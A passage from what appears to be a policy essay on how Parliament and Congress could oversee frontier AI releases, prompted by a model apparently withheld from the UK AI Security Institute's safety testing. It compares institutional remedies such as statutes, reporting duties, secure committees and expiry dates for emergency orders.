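According to Jones, Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to "domestic and international partners", so the government had some say in who would get the model next. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from British testers because the White House asked it to, but neither Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed that the request was the reason. Citing The Telegraph, LBC also reports that the White House changed its mind after Narayan lobbied it.

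Staff at Britain's AISI have signed strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, so they could not have told MPs about the missing model on their own initiative.

| Who | What they controlled | Which legislature could question them | What they could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | When to release the model and who received it | Congress, by subpoena if necessary; Parliament, mostly by invitation | To give AISI the model, to send executives from America to a Commons committee, or to explain its reasons there |
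| White House | Whether to ask for a delay, and whether to threaten export controls | Congress | Any request from Parliament; some requests from Congress, by claiming executive privilege |
| AISI | Its own tests and its relations with the companies | Parliament, though officials speak for their minister | To reveal what it had agreed to keep confidential |
| Cabinet Office | AISI's place in government, and official statements about it | Parliament | To disclose advice to ministers or talks with Washington |
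| AI minister | Policy on testing, lobbying in Washington, and what to tell Parliament | Parliament | To give a full answer, or to attend a committee unless the House ordered it |
| Prime minister | Which minister was in charge, talks with the US president, and whether to propose a law | Parliament, at weekly questions and before the Liaison Committee | To give a full answer |

Thompson advises describing the outcome precisely. If the outcome is that Anthropic released a model without a British test, the main decisions were American, and Anthropic caused it most directly. If the White House made its request before the release, Anthropic could plead compulsion, since the US government had forced it to switch off two models in June. Like the sea captain, it would still have had some choice, though its options were unpleasant. It could have released the model later, or told the public that a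 government had asked it to keep the model from AISI.

MPs had no way to put this to the people who decided. A Commons committee's power to compel a witness depends largely on where the witness is. In November 2018 a committee investigating Facebook wanted internal company documents that an American businessman held. He was visiting London, so Parliament's officials could order him to hand them over, and he did. The committee could not have done that while he was at home in California. Members of Congress could have questioned both Anthropic and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office reportedly made the request, but British MPs cannot make Congress do so. Congress created Cairncross's post by statute and the Senate must approve whoever holds it, so he would find it harder to refuse to appear than a personal adviser to the president would.

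If the failure in question is that Parliament learned of the problem from a newspaper, everyone involved was in London. AISI knew at the time of the release that nobody outside the United States had the model. The Cabinet Office had reportedly ordered an assessment of this risk in August, so it could hardly call the loss unforeseeable. Officials or ministers could have told a committee in the first week of September, but there is no public sign that anyone did. MPs can investigate that failure without help from Washington by asking who knew, when they knew, and who decided not to tell MPs.

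### A statute for AISI

The Office for Budget Responsibility makes the official forecasts for the British economy. The chancellor set it up without legislation in May 2010, and Parliament passed an Act for it the next year. The Act gives it a right to the government information it needs, and the Commons Treasury Committee must agree before the chancellor can appoint or dismiss its head. A similar Act could make AISI independent of ministers, and its director could then tell MPs about a missing model without asking permission.

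LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) went further, arguing that AISI should become the regulator because it already has the technical expertise. Byrne's committee prefers a separate regulator, which would let AISI keep a more cooperative relationship with developers.

The comparison with the budget office has a weakness. The budget office examines government plans, and Parliament can order the government to open its files, whereas AISI examines the products of companies that are mostly in California. Those companies might share less with AISI if it reported directly to MPs, so an Act might leave it freer to speak but less well informed.

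### One minister, or a list of names

Narayan already comes close to being the one minister who answers for AI. But the Foreign Office deals with Washington, the business department deals with investors, and the prime minister decides whether there will be a bill. A named minister without control over any of these could become like the leader Thompson describes, who accepts the blame and closes the inquiry.

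The rules for British banks offer a better model. Since 2016, banks have had to name a senior manager for each important part of their business, and regulators can punish that manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The government could publish a similar list for frontier AI, naming who negotiates access to models, who deals with the American government, and who must tell Parliament when a test does not happen. This would need no new law, but the list would go out of date at every reshuffle. Burnham's reorganisation would have made much of it useless when MPs needed it.

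### Agreements and regular reports

Parliament could require ministers to lay important non-binding agreements before it, as governments already do with treaties. Since 2023, the US Congress has similarly required the State Department to send it the texts of non-binding agreements with foreign governments and other foreign bodies if the agreements are likely to affect foreign policy significantly. A British version could use a similar test for importance and also cover agreements with AI companies.

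Ministers would probably complain about the paperwork, which a high threshold could limit. The risk that the parties would put less in writing is harder to address. The duty also would not have helped in September, when the White House reportedly made a request to two American companies, because there was no agreement for a British minister to lay before Parliament.

A duty to report untested models would cover such a case, because an event would trigger it instead of a document. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 is a precedent for a short deadline. It requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Presidents have disputed other parts of that law but have generally sent reports. If Britain had had the same deadline, MPs would have known about Mythos 5.1 by 3 September.

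Burnham has shown that such reporting is possible. On the day he asked AISI to publish its letter, the government also published his two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026). But he could choose when to write and what to include. When reports are compulsory, officials learn to write them without revealing much. A short form would be harder to evade. It would require the model's name, its release date, the date AISI received the model and the reason for any delay.

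### A committee that can see secret material

Some of the facts that MPs need cannot safely be public, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from a report by METR, an outside evaluator. METR had studied how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Byrne asked for the full report, but Anthropic refused on 4 December, saying that publication could help other developers move faster. The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted the case for not publishing the material but saw no reason to keep it from a committee.

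He is right in principle, since select committees can take evidence in private. But Anthropic may reasonably worry about giving an ordinary committee information that its competitors would value.

The Intelligence and Security Committee is better equipped for this. Its members, who come from both Houses, examine the intelligence agencies and are bound by the Official Secrets Act. It also oversees some security work in the Cabinet Office under a memorandum of understanding with the prime minister, so the committee and the prime minister could agree to add AISI to the memorandum without a new Act.

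However, the prime minister nominates the committee's members and can keep sensitive passages out of its reports. The committee also depends on the government to hand over papers. In February 2026 the government accepted an order from the Commons to publish documents on Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington, with the most sensitive ones going to this committee. Nation.Cymru's *Ministers accused of putting 'obstacles' in way of truth over Mandelson files* (2026) reports that the committee's deputy chairman, Jeremy Wright, complained in May that the government was withholding some papers and redacting others for reasons the order did not allow. Darren Jones, the minister responsible, replied that the government was following its normal practice, for example by removing the names of junior officials. Ministers were able to dispute what they owed the committee even after an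 order from the whole House, so Anthropic can certainly do the same without such an order.

### Technical staff for legislators

Congress had its own technology experts at the Office of Technology Assessment from the early 1970s until it stopped funding the office in 1995. The office had a board with equal numbers from both parties and produced about 750 studies, but critics had complained that it was slow and duplicated other bodies' work. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, still serves both Houses, mainly with short briefings.

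In September, a specialist on a committee's staff with technical knowledge and time to read could have helped a great deal. Anthropic's announcement stated that only American organisations had Mythos 5.1, which implied that the UK's AISI did not. The specialist could have noticed this on the day of the release and suggested a question for Onwurah's letter. The same person might have suggested sharper questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

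Parliament could not match AISI's technical staff, and its own experts would have no right to examine a model. But those experts could still help MPs recognise an evasive answer while the witness is in the room. A few experts attached to the committees would probably help more than a large office writing long studies, because the models change too quickly for such studies to stay current.

### Expiry dates for emergency orders

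Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new regulations. Congress could set similar limits on emergency orders against AI models. With a seven-day limit, Howard Lutnick would have had to justify his June directive to Congress while Anthropic's models were still offline. A 30-day limit would have made no difference, because he lifted the controls after 18 days.

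The United States' experience with time limits is discouraging. A national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. A very short limit is also dangerous, because a restriction on a harmful model could lapse while legislators are away. Congress could avoid this by letting an order continue only if the responsible official gives a committee the evidence by the deadline, in private if necessary.

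The rule would also have to cover what an official gets in return for lifting an order, such as the promises Lutnick obtained from Anthropic. An expiry date that applied only to the directive would have left those promises in force.
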